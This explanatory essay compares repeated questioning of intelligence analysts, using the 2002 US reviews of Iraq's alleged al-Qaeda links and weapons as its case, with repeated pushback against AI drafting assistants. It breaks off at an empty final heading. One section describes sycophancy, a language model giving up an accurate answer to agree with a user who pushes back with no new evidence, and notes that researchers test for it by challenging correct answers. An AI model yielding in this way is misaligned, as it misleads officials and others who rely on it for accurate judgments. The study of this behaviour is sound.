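# Repeated questioning of intelligence analysts and of AI drafting assistants, from the Iraq reviews of 2002 to language models

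## What is repeated questioning, and when does it become politicization?

Intelligence analysts are government employees who study reports about foreign states and armed groups and write assessments of what those reports mean. The officials who use the assessments, such as a minister, a vice president or a senior defence official, are their customers. Repeated questioning occurs when a customer who doubts or dislikes an assessment asks for a review and, if the conclusion doesn't change, asks again, with or without new evidence. This is often ordinary diligence, but it can also shift an assessment toward the answer the customer wants, which intelligence officers and scholars call politicization. The best-known dispute over when diligence becomes politicization concerns the reviews of intelligence on Iraq that senior US officials requested in 2002, the year before the invasion. A similar pattern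 can now arise when an official drafts an assessment with a language model, a computer program that writes text on request, and keeps rejecting its drafts.

### Analysts, customers and the path of an assessment

The presidential commission that examined US intelligence on Iraq's weapons described the analyst's job, in its chapter *Analysis*, as telling policymakers what analysts know, what they don't know, what they think, and why. What analysts think is their judgment, the conclusion they draw from the reports they have. For example, an analyst might read a report that trucks left a factory at night and judge that the factory makes weapons. Another analyst could read the same report and disagree.

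The customers who question analysts are often, a few levels up, their employers. When Wald (2006) wrote *Analysts and Policymakers*, fourteen of the fifteen American intelligence agencies belonged to larger departments such as Defense, Energy and State. Only the CIA was not part of a department. Wald, a former federal judge who had sat on the commission, pointed out that the department agencies answered to their cabinet secretaries as well as to the Director of National Intelligence, who serves at the president's pleasure.

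An assessment starts with raw reports, such as an agent's account, an intercepted call or a satellite photograph. The analyst weighs them against earlier reporting, decides how far to trust each source, and writes a draft. Managers at several levels review the draft and may return it for more work. If the subject concerns more than one agency, the agencies then agree on the text of a joint assessment, a stage called coordination. An agency that cannot agree may record a dissent. The finished paper then goes to the customer. Drawing on 28 years at the CIA, Pillar describes the result in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010) as a negotiated product, which an outside influence can reshape by reaching one or a few of the people involved. He adds that analysts sometimes argue at length over which judgment should come first, because moving a sentence can change a paper's message without changing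 its wording.

The most authoritative paper officials can request is the National Intelligence Estimate, which combines the work of all the relevant agencies on one issue. The Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, finished in October 2002, is the famous example. Most requests are smaller. Officials ask for specific information every day, and the answer may be a short memo. Sending a memo back to the few people who wrote it is much easier than reopening an Estimate that every agency has endorsed.

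### Definitions of politicization

*Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) traces the word "politicization" to the 1930s and finds that the phrase "politicization of intelligence" came into use in English only in the 1970s. The word is nearly always an accusation. The political scientist Richard Betts calls it "a fighting word" (cited in Tomes, 2015, *On the Politicization of Intelligence*), which helps to explain why people who agree on the facts of a case still quarrel over the label.

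Joshua Rovner, a political scientist interviewed in SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, defines politicization as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. He excludes routine contact between analysts and officials, because intelligence agencies could play no part in policy without it. Pillar defines politicization more broadly, including politicians' misleading public use of intelligence even when the analysts' own text is sound.

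Investigators need a definition of politicization that they can check. The commission on which Wald sat asked whether analysts had changed a judgment because a customer intervened, a definition Wald calls "admittedly narrow". The CIA's ombudsman, an officer who hears confidential complaints about politicization, used a broader one: "any unprofessional manipulation of information and judgments" to please policymakers.

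An invented exchange shows the difference between repeated questioning and politicization. A minister asks whether a neighbouring state is arming a militia across the border. The analyst's paper begins by saying that it probably is not. The second page mentions two unconfirmed reports of arms shipments, both from a source with a poor record. The minister, who has already told parliament that the neighbour is behind the militia, sends the paper back and asks her to look again. She looks again, finds nothing new and returns the same text. He sends it back once more, asking whether she is sure and whether she could dig deeper. Her third version still says "probably not", but it opens with the two shipment reports and omits the source's poor record. She made the changes because she was tired of the argument and knew what he would rather read.

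Under the narrow definition, this is not politicization, because the judgment in the third version matches the judgment in the first word for word. Under the ombudsman's definition it clearly is, because an analyst rearranged and trimmed information to please a customer. She could defend the rearranging, since Betts thinks it useful to present assessments in ways that engage policymakers' concerns, and the minister did care about shipments. She has no such defence for deleting the warning about the source. The verdict therefore depends heavily on what counts as "unprofessional", which somebody has to decide for each draft.

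Small changes to the story would affect which definitions apply. If she had altered "probably not" to "possibly" because of the minister's messages, the narrow definition would cover the case. But she might sincerely say that a third reading had changed her mind. Pillar thinks investigators can prove very few instances because nobody can show what the same service would have written in a different political climate. If she had refused to touch the paper, neither definition would apply, but Robert Hutchings, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, would still have objected. In remarks that Wald quotes, he applied the word "politicization" to officials who return "day after day with the same complaint and the same instruction" to find support for a conclusion they have already reached. He argued that even an attempt that analysts resist creates a climate of intimidation. People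 still disagree about which standard the Iraq inquiries should have used.

Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook on intelligence is widely used, lists types of politicization instead of offering a single test. In Tomes's summary, analysts may deliberately alter assessments to support a policy, policymakers may use procedural rules to steer what analysts produce, and policymakers may cherry-pick among competing assessments. In the remaining type, which is closest to repeated questioning, repeated negative reactions to conclusions lead analysts to alter their future reporting to avoid more of the same. For example, an analyst might hold firm on the militia but, a month later, leave a reassuring judgment out of a paper on the neighbour's missile tests because she cannot face another round. No customer has intervened on the missile paper, so an investigator cannot find the change by comparing drafts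 from before and after an intervention.

Pressure can also reach a draft through the analysts' own chiefs. Pillar describes how John McCone, Director of Central Intelligence under President Kennedy, lost standing at the White House after an estimate judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. A few months later, McCone sent back a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed the military and civilian officials who were more optimistic about the war. The analysts revised it. Events bore out the first draft, and McCone apologised to the analysts. In this account no customer had to intervene in the draft, so the case fits the ombudsman's definition well and the narrow one badly.

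### Why customers are right to ask again

The Senate committee that reviewed the Iraq intelligence observed in *Understanding Intelligence Analysis* that an analyst can do meticulous, skilful work and still be completely wrong, and that careless work sometimes turns out right. An official about to act on a paper therefore has good reason to ask how firm its judgments are. A judgment that was sound when written may also need another look when new reports arrive.

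Intelligence officers' own preferences can also distort analysis. Warner calls this "bottom-up" politicization, and calls distortion by customers' preferences "top-down". In his main American example of bottom-up politicization, the CIA's economic analysts argued from 1965 to 1970 that Cambodia's Prince Sihanouk would not let North Vietnam move arms through the port of Sihanoukville. Customers were right to keep questioning this view, which the analysts kept as contrary signs accumulated and gave up only in mid-1970, when the Cambodian officers who had deposed Sihanouk supplied proof. A CIA historian later interviewed participants and found that some had believed the US military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia, and had been determined not to give it an excuse.

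In the passage that Wald quotes, the commission calls good-faith efforts to understand the basis of a judgment entirely legitimate, even when officials ask because they dislike the conclusion or want evidence for a policy they favour. New Paradigms Forum's *Relations Between Intelligence Analysts and Policymakers* goes further and credits hard questioning with improving the work on Iraq and terrorism. In its account, analysts rechecked their material, found some additional connections and sharpened their reasoning, and customers came to accept that evidence for deep ties was lacking. Others describe the same episode as pressure.

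A lack of questioning also does harm. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) treats neglect as a failure in its own right, in which policymakers ignore intelligence and lose a check on their own beliefs. Analysts can cause it by withdrawing from policy to protect their objectivity, a habit that Sherman Kent, an early theorist of American intelligence, called the "sickness of irresponsibility". A rule against second requests would encourage both neglect by policymakers and withdrawal by analysts.

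### Where testing turns into pressure

Wald reports a consensus that it is improper for a customer to try to have an analyst transferred over a disagreement, and a strong presumption that customers may not rewrite an agency's findings. Repeated questioning stops short of both, and she leaves open when it becomes illegitimate. A sceptic told her that in business, a mid-level official who gets several visits from the chief executive soon knows how his report should read. Wald was not sure, since the chief executive might only mean that the work is important and should be done right. Because the same visits fit both readings, it is more useful to look at what comes with the request than to count the visits.

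One test is whether the customer gives the analyst something new to work on, such as a fresh report or a weak step in her reasoning. If so, a changed answer may have a good reason behind it. A single request to "look again" with nothing new is still fair, since people overlook things. But by the third version, the analyst in the example has learned only one thing since the first, that the minister is still unhappy. If her paper changes at that point, his unhappiness is the most likely cause.

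It also matters whether the customer tests welcome answers as hard as unwelcome ones. Pillar describes managers who ask tougher questions of drafts that will annoy a policymaker, demand more proof for them and return them more often. Suppose an office makes twenty errors in a year, ten in the direction the minister likes and ten in the other, and a second look catches half the errors in any paper that gets one, without adding new ones. If only the unwelcome papers get a second look, five unwelcome errors remain beside ten welcome ones. The papers are more accurate on average, but the office's overall output has tilted toward the minister. A reviewer who examined the requests one at a time would find no fault, because each second look was good practice.

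The effect of repeated questioning also depends on whether the customer prefers a particular answer and whether the analyst knows it. "Are you sure?" doesn't push the analyst in any particular direction when it comes from an official who has taken no position, but it does when it comes from a minister who has committed himself in parliament. Pillar thinks that most politicization of analysts' work depends on this awareness, which analysts can get from officials' public arguments without being told anything in private. Nearly every analyst will know the customer's preference on a contested issue, so that knowledge alone doesn't prove politicization. It does indicate which way a judgment would move if it moved for the wrong reason.

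### The same question put to a language model

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. An official or an analyst can use one as a drafting assistant, pasting in reports and asking for an assessment and then for revisions. Each message from the user or reply from the model is a turn. The input for a new reply normally includes the earlier turns, so an objection in the second turn can still affect the text in the tenth. Pushback is a user's message that rejects or doubts the model's answer. It may include a new report or point out a mistake. Pushback that contains no evidence and no other answer, such as "Are you sure?", is an empty challenge, the equivalent of the minister's "look again". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers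 have tested for it, mostly outside intelligence work, by challenging correct answers.

An official has the same good reasons to question a drafting assistant as to question an analyst, and at least one more. Models state falsehoods confidently, and the same model can give different answers to the same question, so asking again is a sensible way to check whether an answer is stable. He may want to add a report that has just arrived. He may also want a different answer because "probably not" doesn't suit a speech he has to give. Whatever the reason, each repeat request takes him a few seconds, and he doesn't have to face a colleague who has already answered him.

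## What happened in the 2002 reviews of Iraq's alleged links to al-Qaeda?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior US officials repeatedly asked whether Saddam Hussein's government had worked with al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks. The CIA wrote five main papers on Iraq and terrorism between September 2001 and January 2003. Its analysts found scattered contacts and some reports of training, but they did not conclude in any of the three papers Congress received that Iraq and al-Qaeda were running operations together. Officials who read the CIA's work had more success influencing the text around that judgment than the judgment itself.

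### The first requests

Richard Clarke, then the White House counterterrorism chief, recalled in a memoir that on 12 September 2001 President Bush told him three times to go back and look for "any shred" of evidence that Saddam was involved in the attacks. Clarke had told the president that the intelligence agencies already blamed al-Qaeda. The request was reasonable, since any president would want to know whether a state had helped the attackers. But repeating it seems to have given Clarke no new information except a clearer idea of which answer interested the president. His office then sent the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, a memo concluding that only some anecdotal evidence linked Iraq to al-Qaeda.

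Levin (2004), in *Report of an Inquiry into the Alternative Analysis of the Issue*, cites the episode as a sign that the administration saw the attacks as an opportunity to go after Saddam. The minority staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee conducted the inquiry for Carl Levin, the committee's senior Democrat, so its conclusions are those of one party.

On 21 September the CIA sent a paper on possible Iraqi involvement to the small group of officials who receive the President's Daily Brief, a summary of the most sensitive intelligence. One of them asked for more, and in October the agency sent a paper on Iraq's ties to terrorism in general. The CIA later used much of the September material in a longer analysis and, National Journal reported, found little evidence of collaboration with al-Qaeda. The agency had long established that Iraq supported other groups, including Palestinian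 ones. An official could therefore truthfully say that Iraq backed terrorists and let listeners assume that this included al-Qaeda.

### The June 2002 paper

Several senior officials were still interested, so in October 2001 the CIA director's Counterterrorism Center began a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda alone. Analysts from two offices worked on it over the next eight months. Analysts in the CIA's regional office for the Near East and South Asia wanted several sources for a claim before basing a judgment on it. Analysts in the Center, whose work supported operations against terrorists, looked for any connection that might be useful. The Center's managers found the drafts unsatisfactory and finished the paper without the regional office's agreement.

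Jami Miscik, who led the CIA's analysts as deputy director for intelligence, had the agency's Counterterrorist Center publish *Iraq and al-Qaida: Interpreting a Murky Relationship* on 21 June 2002. Its opening note described the approach as "purposefully aggressive", because any sign of a relationship could mean great danger to the United States. Miscik later told Senate investigators that she had asked for "a speculative piece" that would "stretch to the maximum the evidence you had".

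As Levin describes it, stretching the evidence meant lowering the standard for including reports. If one reliable source reported that an Iraqi officer had met an al-Qaeda member and nobody else confirmed it, the regional office would have left the report out of its judgments, but the Center's writers would have included it. They still excluded unconfirmed reports from doubtful sources. Even with the lower standard, they found no conclusive evidence of cooperation on specific terrorist operations.

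A clearly labeled worst case is a legitimate kind of analysis, and this one was informative because even the most generous reading of the reliable evidence fell short of a partnership. But such an analysis can mislead customers who ignore the label. A Defense Intelligence Agency analyst on loan to the Pentagon's policy office reviewed the paper and praised its collection of reports, but advised officials to read it only for its content and said that "CIA's interpretation ought to be ignored". Her chief there, Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, passed the critique to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz. Following her advice would mean accepting the reports that the CIA had stretched to include while ignoring the caution that went with them.

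### The complaint to the ombudsman

Four days after publication, an analyst complained confidentially to the CIA's ombudsman that readers of the paper couldn't tell that the regional office had not agreed to it. The ombudsman spoke to about 24 people. About half a dozen mentioned "pressure" from the administration, and several others implied it. Only one or two mentioned repeated questions, though he believed the others often meant those too.

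Some of the analysts he interviewed thought the constant requests to re-examine the links were unreasonable and wasted their time. Others thought the requests were justified because the extra searching had turned up information they had missed. Several of the staff who delivered papers to customers sided with the customers and described the CIA's first answers as "reflexive, pat and inadequate".

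The ombudsman also tried to ask everyone whether they had felt pressured to take their analysis in a direction they weren't comfortable with. Every answer was an emphatic no, although he believed most people thought he was asking about pressure from inside the agency. He concluded that nobody had politicized the paper and that the complaint reflected a real difference between the two offices' jobs. Miscik gave a similar explanation, saying that she had been moving responsibility for terrorism judgments from the regional office to the Center and that some people had taken it badly.

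Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed a much harsher remark to the ombudsman. According to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), he told reporters that the ombudsman had described "hammering" on analysts worse than anything in the ombudsman's 32 years of service. This account is second-hand, and Rockefeller was arguing that day that his committee had defined pressure too narrowly. But the remark doesn't contradict the ombudsman's verdict on the paper, because officials can push harder than ever without analysts politicizing what they write.

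### Feith's office and the meeting of 20 August

By the summer of 2002, some policymakers had gone from questioning intelligence analysts to producing their own analysis. Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, traced the sequence at a February 2007 hearing, the transcript of which was published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). It began in January 2002, when Wolfowitz asked Feith to assess the links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Gimble found it interesting that Wolfowitz had given an intelligence task to a policy office when the Pentagon had its own intelligence staff.

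The analyst on loan to Feith searched old files and found reports from the mid-1990s that analysts hadn't used in their recent papers. She asked her home agency to republish them or add them to finished papers, but the people she approached weren't interested. On 25 July she wrote a memo arguing that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a close relationship. A senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency checked all 26 of its points and disagreed with more than half.

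Pentagon staff had meanwhile turned the material into a briefing, which Rumsfeld heard on 8 August. He told them to take it to George Tenet, the director of the CIA. They briefed Tenet on 15 August but left out a slide that criticised the intelligence agencies' methods. The Pentagon later said the slide would have distracted from the substance.

Accounts of the meeting differ. Tenet told the briefers that their work was useful, but later told the inspector general's staff that he had disagreed with it and was only trying to end the meeting politely. In his memoir he wrote that one briefer, Christina Shelton, had called the matter "an open-and-shut case". Shelton denied this in an article, *Iraq, al-Qaeda and Tenet's Equivocation* (Almendron), and said she had stressed how hard it was to know the full extent of a covert relationship. Tenet still agreed to hold back the CIA's next paper, *Iraqi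 Support for Terrorism*, until his analysts had talked to Feith's staff.

Analysts from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency attended the coordination meeting for that paper on 20 August, along with two of Feith's staff. The analysts who spoke to Senate investigators said they had never been to another coordination meeting in which policy staff took part, but that the two visitors got no special treatment. Participants discussed each point and accepted it only if the group agreed.

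The visitors mainly objected to the draft's tone and to what they considered too many caveats. They also wanted it to mention an alleged meeting in Prague in April 2001 between Mohammed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. Czech intelligence had reported the meeting, but US agencies had come to doubt it by late spring 2002. The analysts offered to let the visitors record their disagreements in footnotes. The visitors declined because they worked for a policy office and it wasn't their place to footnote an intelligence paper.

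On 16 September Feith's staff gave the briefing again, this time at the White House, to the deputy national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, and the vice president's chief of staff, Lewis Libby. They had restored the slide criticising the agencies, and another slide listed the Prague meeting as a "known" contact. Tenet didn't learn of this briefing until February 2004, when Levin raised it at a hearing.

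The CIA sent *Iraqi Support for Terrorism* to twelve senior officials on 19 September 2002. In January 2003 it issued a version for more readers, which left out the most sensitive details about sources and added new information from detainees. In that version the analysts compared Iraq and al-Qaeda to "two independent actors trying to exploit each other". They had no credible information that Iraq knew of the September 2001 attacks in advance.

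### The count of 32 requested changes

The CIA did not tell the Senate Intelligence Committee which changes had come from Feith's staff, but Levin's staff worked it out from documents they obtained. They compared the changes that Feith's staff had requested, in conversation and in writing, with the finished paper. Feith's staff had asked for at least 32 changes, including adding raw reports that the analysts had left out, deleting others, and describing some issues and reports differently. The analysts made 16 of the changes, as requested or with caveats, and did not make 14. Levin's staff could not determine the outcome of the other 2.

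The analysts did not change their main judgment. Levin, who was looking for distortion, found that they had kept information they considered dubious out of their judgments and had remained sceptical of a close relationship. The 14 refusals also show that they could say no to the staff of a very senior customer, which is evidence against the claim that Feith's office dictated the CIA's conclusions.

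The CIA still made half of the requested changes, and Levin says that they brought questionable raw reports into the paper. Once a report appears in a finished CIA paper, an official can quote it without the judgment beside it and truthfully say that it comes from the CIA. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that a foreign security service had reported a meeting between bin Laden and a senior Iraqi intelligence official in Khartoum. Levin thinks Powell was relying on a report that had reached the foreign service through two unidentified intermediaries. It placed bin Laden near Khartoum in July 1996, two months after he had left Sudan for Afghanistan. Levin doesn't claim that Feith's staff put this report into the CIA's paper, so the example shows only that a weak report can end up in a speech to the United Nations.

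A firm judgment did little to restrain what officials said in public. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared their statements with the intelligence they had at the time. The committee found that the administration had departed from its own agencies' conclusions in two areas, one of which was Iraq's relationship with al-Qaeda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*.

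The count has serious limits as a measure of pressure. The documents were still secret, so Levin could not publish the 16 changes, and outsiders cannot tell whether they were important. Gimble told the senators that he understood the CIA's changes to be minor. The count also doesn't show why the analysts agreed to each change. Some may have been improvements, since Feith's staff did bring reports that the analysts had left out, and new material like that makes a second request fair. There is no normal rate to compare the count with, either. If agencies usually accept half of each other's proposals during coordination, 16 out of 32 is unremarkable.

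This was not politicization under the narrow definition, which requires a changed judgment. Under the ombudsman's broader definition, the answer depends on what the analysts believed when they let the disputed reports in, which the count can't show. They were doing their job if they thought the reports were worth including with a caveat, but they were manipulating information to please a customer if they thought the reports were poor and included them to get the paper finished.

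### Pressure felt, judgments unchanged

The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that many analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee they had felt pressure over Iraq and al-Qaeda, especially from the Defense Department. Officials had repeatedly sent them back to old reports to see what they had missed. None said political pressure had changed a judgment. The deputy head of the CIA's terrorism analysis office described intense pressure to get the answer right. A senior Defense Intelligence Agency officer recalled that some people in Rumsfeld's office already believed in the link and thought he was wrong, but never asked him to change his position. He thought they had in some ways made him and his colleagues better analysts.

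Rockefeller and other Democrats on the committee did not think this settled the matter. In a dissent, they called the August meeting "clear evidence" that the administration was politicizing analysis. The analysts' denials deserve limited weight, because an analyst who said otherwise would be confessing to professional misconduct. The papers are better evidence because investigators can compare them. The committee's staff compared the three it had received and found them highly consistent.

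Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), a team of former senior intelligence officers working under contract to the CIA, also found that the agencies "remained firm" in judging that Iraq and al-Qaeda had no operational or collaborative relationship. Their report, *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, attributed the analysts' aggressive approach and "exhaustive and repetitive searches" for links to a constant stream of questions. It left open whether this climate had also harmed the quality of analysis. The team thought pressure might have worked differently on the weapons question, where analysts and their customers already agreed. Outsiders can't check much of the work behind these findings, because the team's two earlier reports were still secret when the National Security Archive's *White House Ignored CIA Warnings on Iraq* (2005) appeared.

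### Miscik's refusals

Evidence that anyone at the CIA refused outright to go over the links again is weaker. In one account, Miscik, who had ordered the stretched paper in June, threatened to resign unless the White House stopped pressing her over the agency's refusal to affirm the links. The political scientist Daniel Nexon discusses the story in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), quoting a reply by Robert Jervis, a scholar of intelligence failures, to a critic who had raised it in a book review. This is an indirect source, and Jervis doesn't give Miscik's words or a date.

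Miscik herself recalls a different refusal in CNNMoney's *Miscik's secret CIA memo* (2007). She says that in November 2004 she turned down a request from Vice President Cheney's office to declassify part of a CIA report that would have helped to justify the war. When the agency's new director objected, she sent him word that "sometimes saying no to the Vice President is what we get paid for". She also wrote him a memo arguing that telling only half the story had got the agency into trouble before. The memo makes the earlier account more believable but doesn't confirm it, because it concerned the release of an existing text nearly two years after the last of the al-Qaeda papers.

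Jervis used the resignation story to argue against the claim that the intelligence was politicized. He reasoned that if pressure explained what analysts wrote, their judgments on Iraq and terrorism should have moved toward the administration's view, but they never did. Nexon replied that officials choose their fights and are more likely to threaten resignation over one they expect to win, so they could have held firm on al-Qaeda and still given way on other issues.

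### Feith's defence and the inspector general's review

Feith argues that his staff were correcting a bias in the CIA's work. In *Misconception 2*, on the website for his memoir *War and Decision*, he writes that the dispute began with criticism that the CIA was politicizing its own reporting. In a slide shown at the White House, his staff accused the agencies of demanding something close to courtroom proof, underestimating how hard Iraq and al-Qaeda would work to hide a relationship, and assuming that a secular government and Islamists would not cooperate.

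Levin answers each charge. The analysts had deliberately relaxed their standards for the June paper, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that they demanded courtroom proof. The point about secrecy is fair up to a limit, since two careful organisations might leave few traces, but pushed far enough it treats a lack of evidence as evidence. On cooperation, Levin points out that the analysts were relying on reports. Two reliable ones indicated that Saddam saw Islamic extremism as a threat to his government, and another indicated that he had tried to stop young Iraqis from joining al-Qaeda. Al-Qaeda detainees gave conflicting accounts.

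Feith also quotes official findings in his defense. The presidential commission on Iraq's weapons found no politicization, even under the ombudsman's broader definition, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that nobody it interviewed reported pressure to change a conclusion about terrorism. At the 2007 hearing, two Republican senators defended his office. James Inhofe argued that its probing had improved the CIA's work, and Gimble agreed that the analysts had gone back to information they probably wouldn't otherwise have looked at. Saxby Chambliss pointed out that Feith's staff had collected no intelligence and that the Czech service had stood by its Prague source until 2006.

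Gimble's review took a year and drew on interviews with 72 people. He concluded that Feith's office had done nothing illegal or unauthorized, but that some of its work was "inappropriate" because it gave officials intelligence assessments that differed from the agencies' consensus without making this clear. He answered most of Levin's questions in Levin's favour, but rejected the charge that Feith had misled Congress when he sent it corrected material in 2004, which is a reason to treat Levin's other accusations with some care. The review also wasn't wholly independent of Levin, since it cited his report as evidence, as Chambliss noted.

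Feith's former office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, had disputed the draft in detail. Its *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007) opens with a list of "key errors". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon*, Feith calls it "bizarre" to describe work as both authorized and inappropriate. But a superior can authorize work that breaks professional norms, and Gimble's objection was narrow. He accepted that officials may disagree with the intelligence agencies, provided they tell decision-makers that they are doing so. A footnote in the September paper or one more slide at the White House would have partly met this condition. Feith's staff had declined the footnotes, saying that a policy office shouldn't write intelligence. Four weeks later they presented their own reading of the intelligence to Hadley and Libby. Gimble made no recommendations because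 he thought changes in relations between the Pentagon and the agencies had made a repeat much less likely.

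## Did the same pressure shape the judgments on Iraq's weapons?

The CIA's findings on al-Qaeda disappointed senior officials, but it agreed with them about Iraq's weapons. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Both judgments were wrong. Two official inquiries looked for analysts who had changed a weapons judgment because of political pressure and found none. Critics reply that analysts can be influenced without an order, because they know what officials want. The record gives little support to the charge that officials dictated the judgments, but it doesn't settle whether the political climate made analysts more certain than their evidence justified.

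### The October 2002 estimate

On biological weapons, the agencies grew more confident while relying on the same source. Wald traces their wording from December 2000, when the CIA wrote that a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological weapons, but that it could not confirm this. By October 2001 it was writing that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. A year later, in the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed such weapons. The source was an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story and whose foreign handlers would not let American officers interview him.

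The estimate also raised the upper limit for Iraq's chemical stock from the 100 metric tons of earlier assessments to 500. Rovner, in his essay for FPRI, says that the increase was not based on new information and that analysts took the figure from the size of Iraq's stock before the 1991 Gulf War. Analysts thought satellite photographs showed more activity at suspected chemical sites, but according to Wald, at least part of that increase probably came from photographing the sites more often.

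The nuclear judgment depended on some high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Without the tubes, neither agency would have judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, didn't think the tubes were for centrifuges, but Iraq's other purchases and activities persuaded it that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The drafters covered the disagreement about the tubes with the phrase "most agencies believe". Only the State Department disagreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

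The presidential WMD Commission, on which Wald sat, called the agencies "dead wrong" on almost all of their prewar weapons judgments in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). The Senate Intelligence Committee had already concluded that the agencies either overstated their weapons claims or lacked the intelligence to support them, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*. Wald thinks analysts were too attached to the assumption that Saddam still had weapons, which they based on his past use of chemical weapons and his obstruction of United Nations inspectors. In effect, they demanded proof that he didn't have them.

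No customer seems to have sent this estimate back. Senator Richard Durbin of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested it on 9 September 2002 and wanted it within three weeks, although such papers usually take several months. The intelligence officers who led the drafting told the Commission that policymakers hadn't discussed the conclusions with them and had only pressed them to finish on time.

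In May 2002 the White House asked for a public, unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, which the staff wrote alongside the classified estimate. When they tried to make the two texts agree, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the main judgments, and the public version sounded more certain than the classified one. Wald counts forty caveats in the classified estimate, fifteen of which are missing from the public version. The Commission attributed the omissions to an unusual drafting process.

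### What the two inquiries found

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) took a year to produce. The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and tried to disregard postwar discoveries until they had finished analysing the prewar material. A chapter on pressure over weapons covers the cases of five officials, including a State Department analyst and two people from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

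The committee found no evidence that administration officials had tried "to coerce, influence or pressure" analysts into changing their weapons judgments, according to the excerpts in OnTheIssues' *The Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* (2004). It also held that analysts should expect repeated questions about threats. That standard is reasonable, but it made it harder for the committee to recognise a case in which repeated questions did harm.

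Republicans and Democrats on the committee agreed about the intelligence failures but disagreed about their cause. The Democrats declared a "major disagreement" and saw ample evidence that top officials had intimidated analysts, the Los Angeles Times reported. Senator Rockefeller told reporters that a "cascade of statements" about Iraq's weapons and its alleged al-Qaeda links had itself created pressure, according to The Independent. A Democratic aide said some analysts had told the committee they felt a need to emphasise one piece of evidence over another, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Committee to release critical Iraq investigation*. If those analysts shifted their emphasis to please a customer, that would be politicization under the ombudsman's definition. The aide's summary doesn't identify the analysts or the evidence, or explain why they felt that need.

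The bipartisan WMD Commission reported the following year and reached the same conclusion as the committee's majority. It questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them denied that political pressure had changed any of their judgments. Many said they could not see how the reports they had could have led them to any other conclusion. The former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau said that policymakers "never once" pressed for a "right" answer on Iraq. He is a good witness because his bureau had dissented on the nuclear question and would have been an obvious target for pressure.

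The Commission also found no politicization under the ombudsman's broader definition, but on thinner evidence. The ombudsman's formal inquiry into the weapons analysis, in November 2003, concerned the CIA's apparent delay in reconsidering its position after the invasion, not the writing of the estimate. His office's charter also counts unintentional distortion that comes from poor professional practice. The Commission found something close to this: the climate of impending war had influenced some of the analysts' poor work and made them too willing to accept dubious information. It did not call this politicization because the analysts had sincerely believed their judgments, but a sincere analyst can still distort a judgment unintentionally.

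### Conformity inside the agencies

An Energy Department analyst told the Commission that his department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Wald takes the remark to mean that the department voted with the majority partly because it did not want to contradict the case for war. Department staff also said that nobody had put political pressure on them, directly or indirectly.

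The remark could mean that Energy's staff feared angering officials, or that they feared wrongly reassuring the country a year after September 11. Neither fear is a good reason for a judgment about uranium. This was not politicization under the narrow definition, because no customer intervened. But a second dissent, from the department with the most expertise, would have made the nuclear case look much weaker to readers of the estimate.

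Former analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons analysis, also told the Commission that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus on Iraq and discouraged those that didn't. Wald suggests that such managers may have been passing on pressure from higher up, since the heads of the agencies have the most contact with senior policymakers. The Commission thought poor technique and a bureaucratic drift toward consensus had done more harm than politics. But it added that some analysts probably judged that other conclusions would be unwelcome, which made real debate harder.

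In an employee survey in April 2004, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. The share among all CIA analysts was higher, at 23 percent. The survey therefore shows that a good many CIA analysts, whatever their subject, worked for managers they found hard to contradict, but not that Iraq made managers unusually intolerant.

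One of the Commission's endnotes gives a less familiar figure from the same survey. Seven percent of WINPAC's analysts said they had experienced or seen a case in which someone changed a judgment to suit a customer's preference. That is politicization in the narrow sense, and it seems to conflict with the unanimous denials in the interviews. But the question covered every subject, not only Iraq, and several people may have seen the same incident, so the figure doesn't show how many judgments were changed. The Commission reported it without following it up.

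After the war, WINPAC's managers treated dissenters badly. In late 2003, an analyst who had investigated Curveball in Iraq argued that Curveball was a fabricator. The analyst's office director accused him of "making waves", and he was later asked to leave the center. Another analyst who pressed for a new assessment of chemical weapons was also told to leave. A former WINPAC analyst told the Commission that the managers worried about how a retreat would look to the CIA's leadership and to "downtown", meaning the policymakers. The CIA's inspector general gave more ordinary reasons for the delay, such as waiting until American officers could interview Curveball. These events came too late to explain the estimate, but they are evidence of how the same managers handled unwelcome news.

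### The vice president's visits

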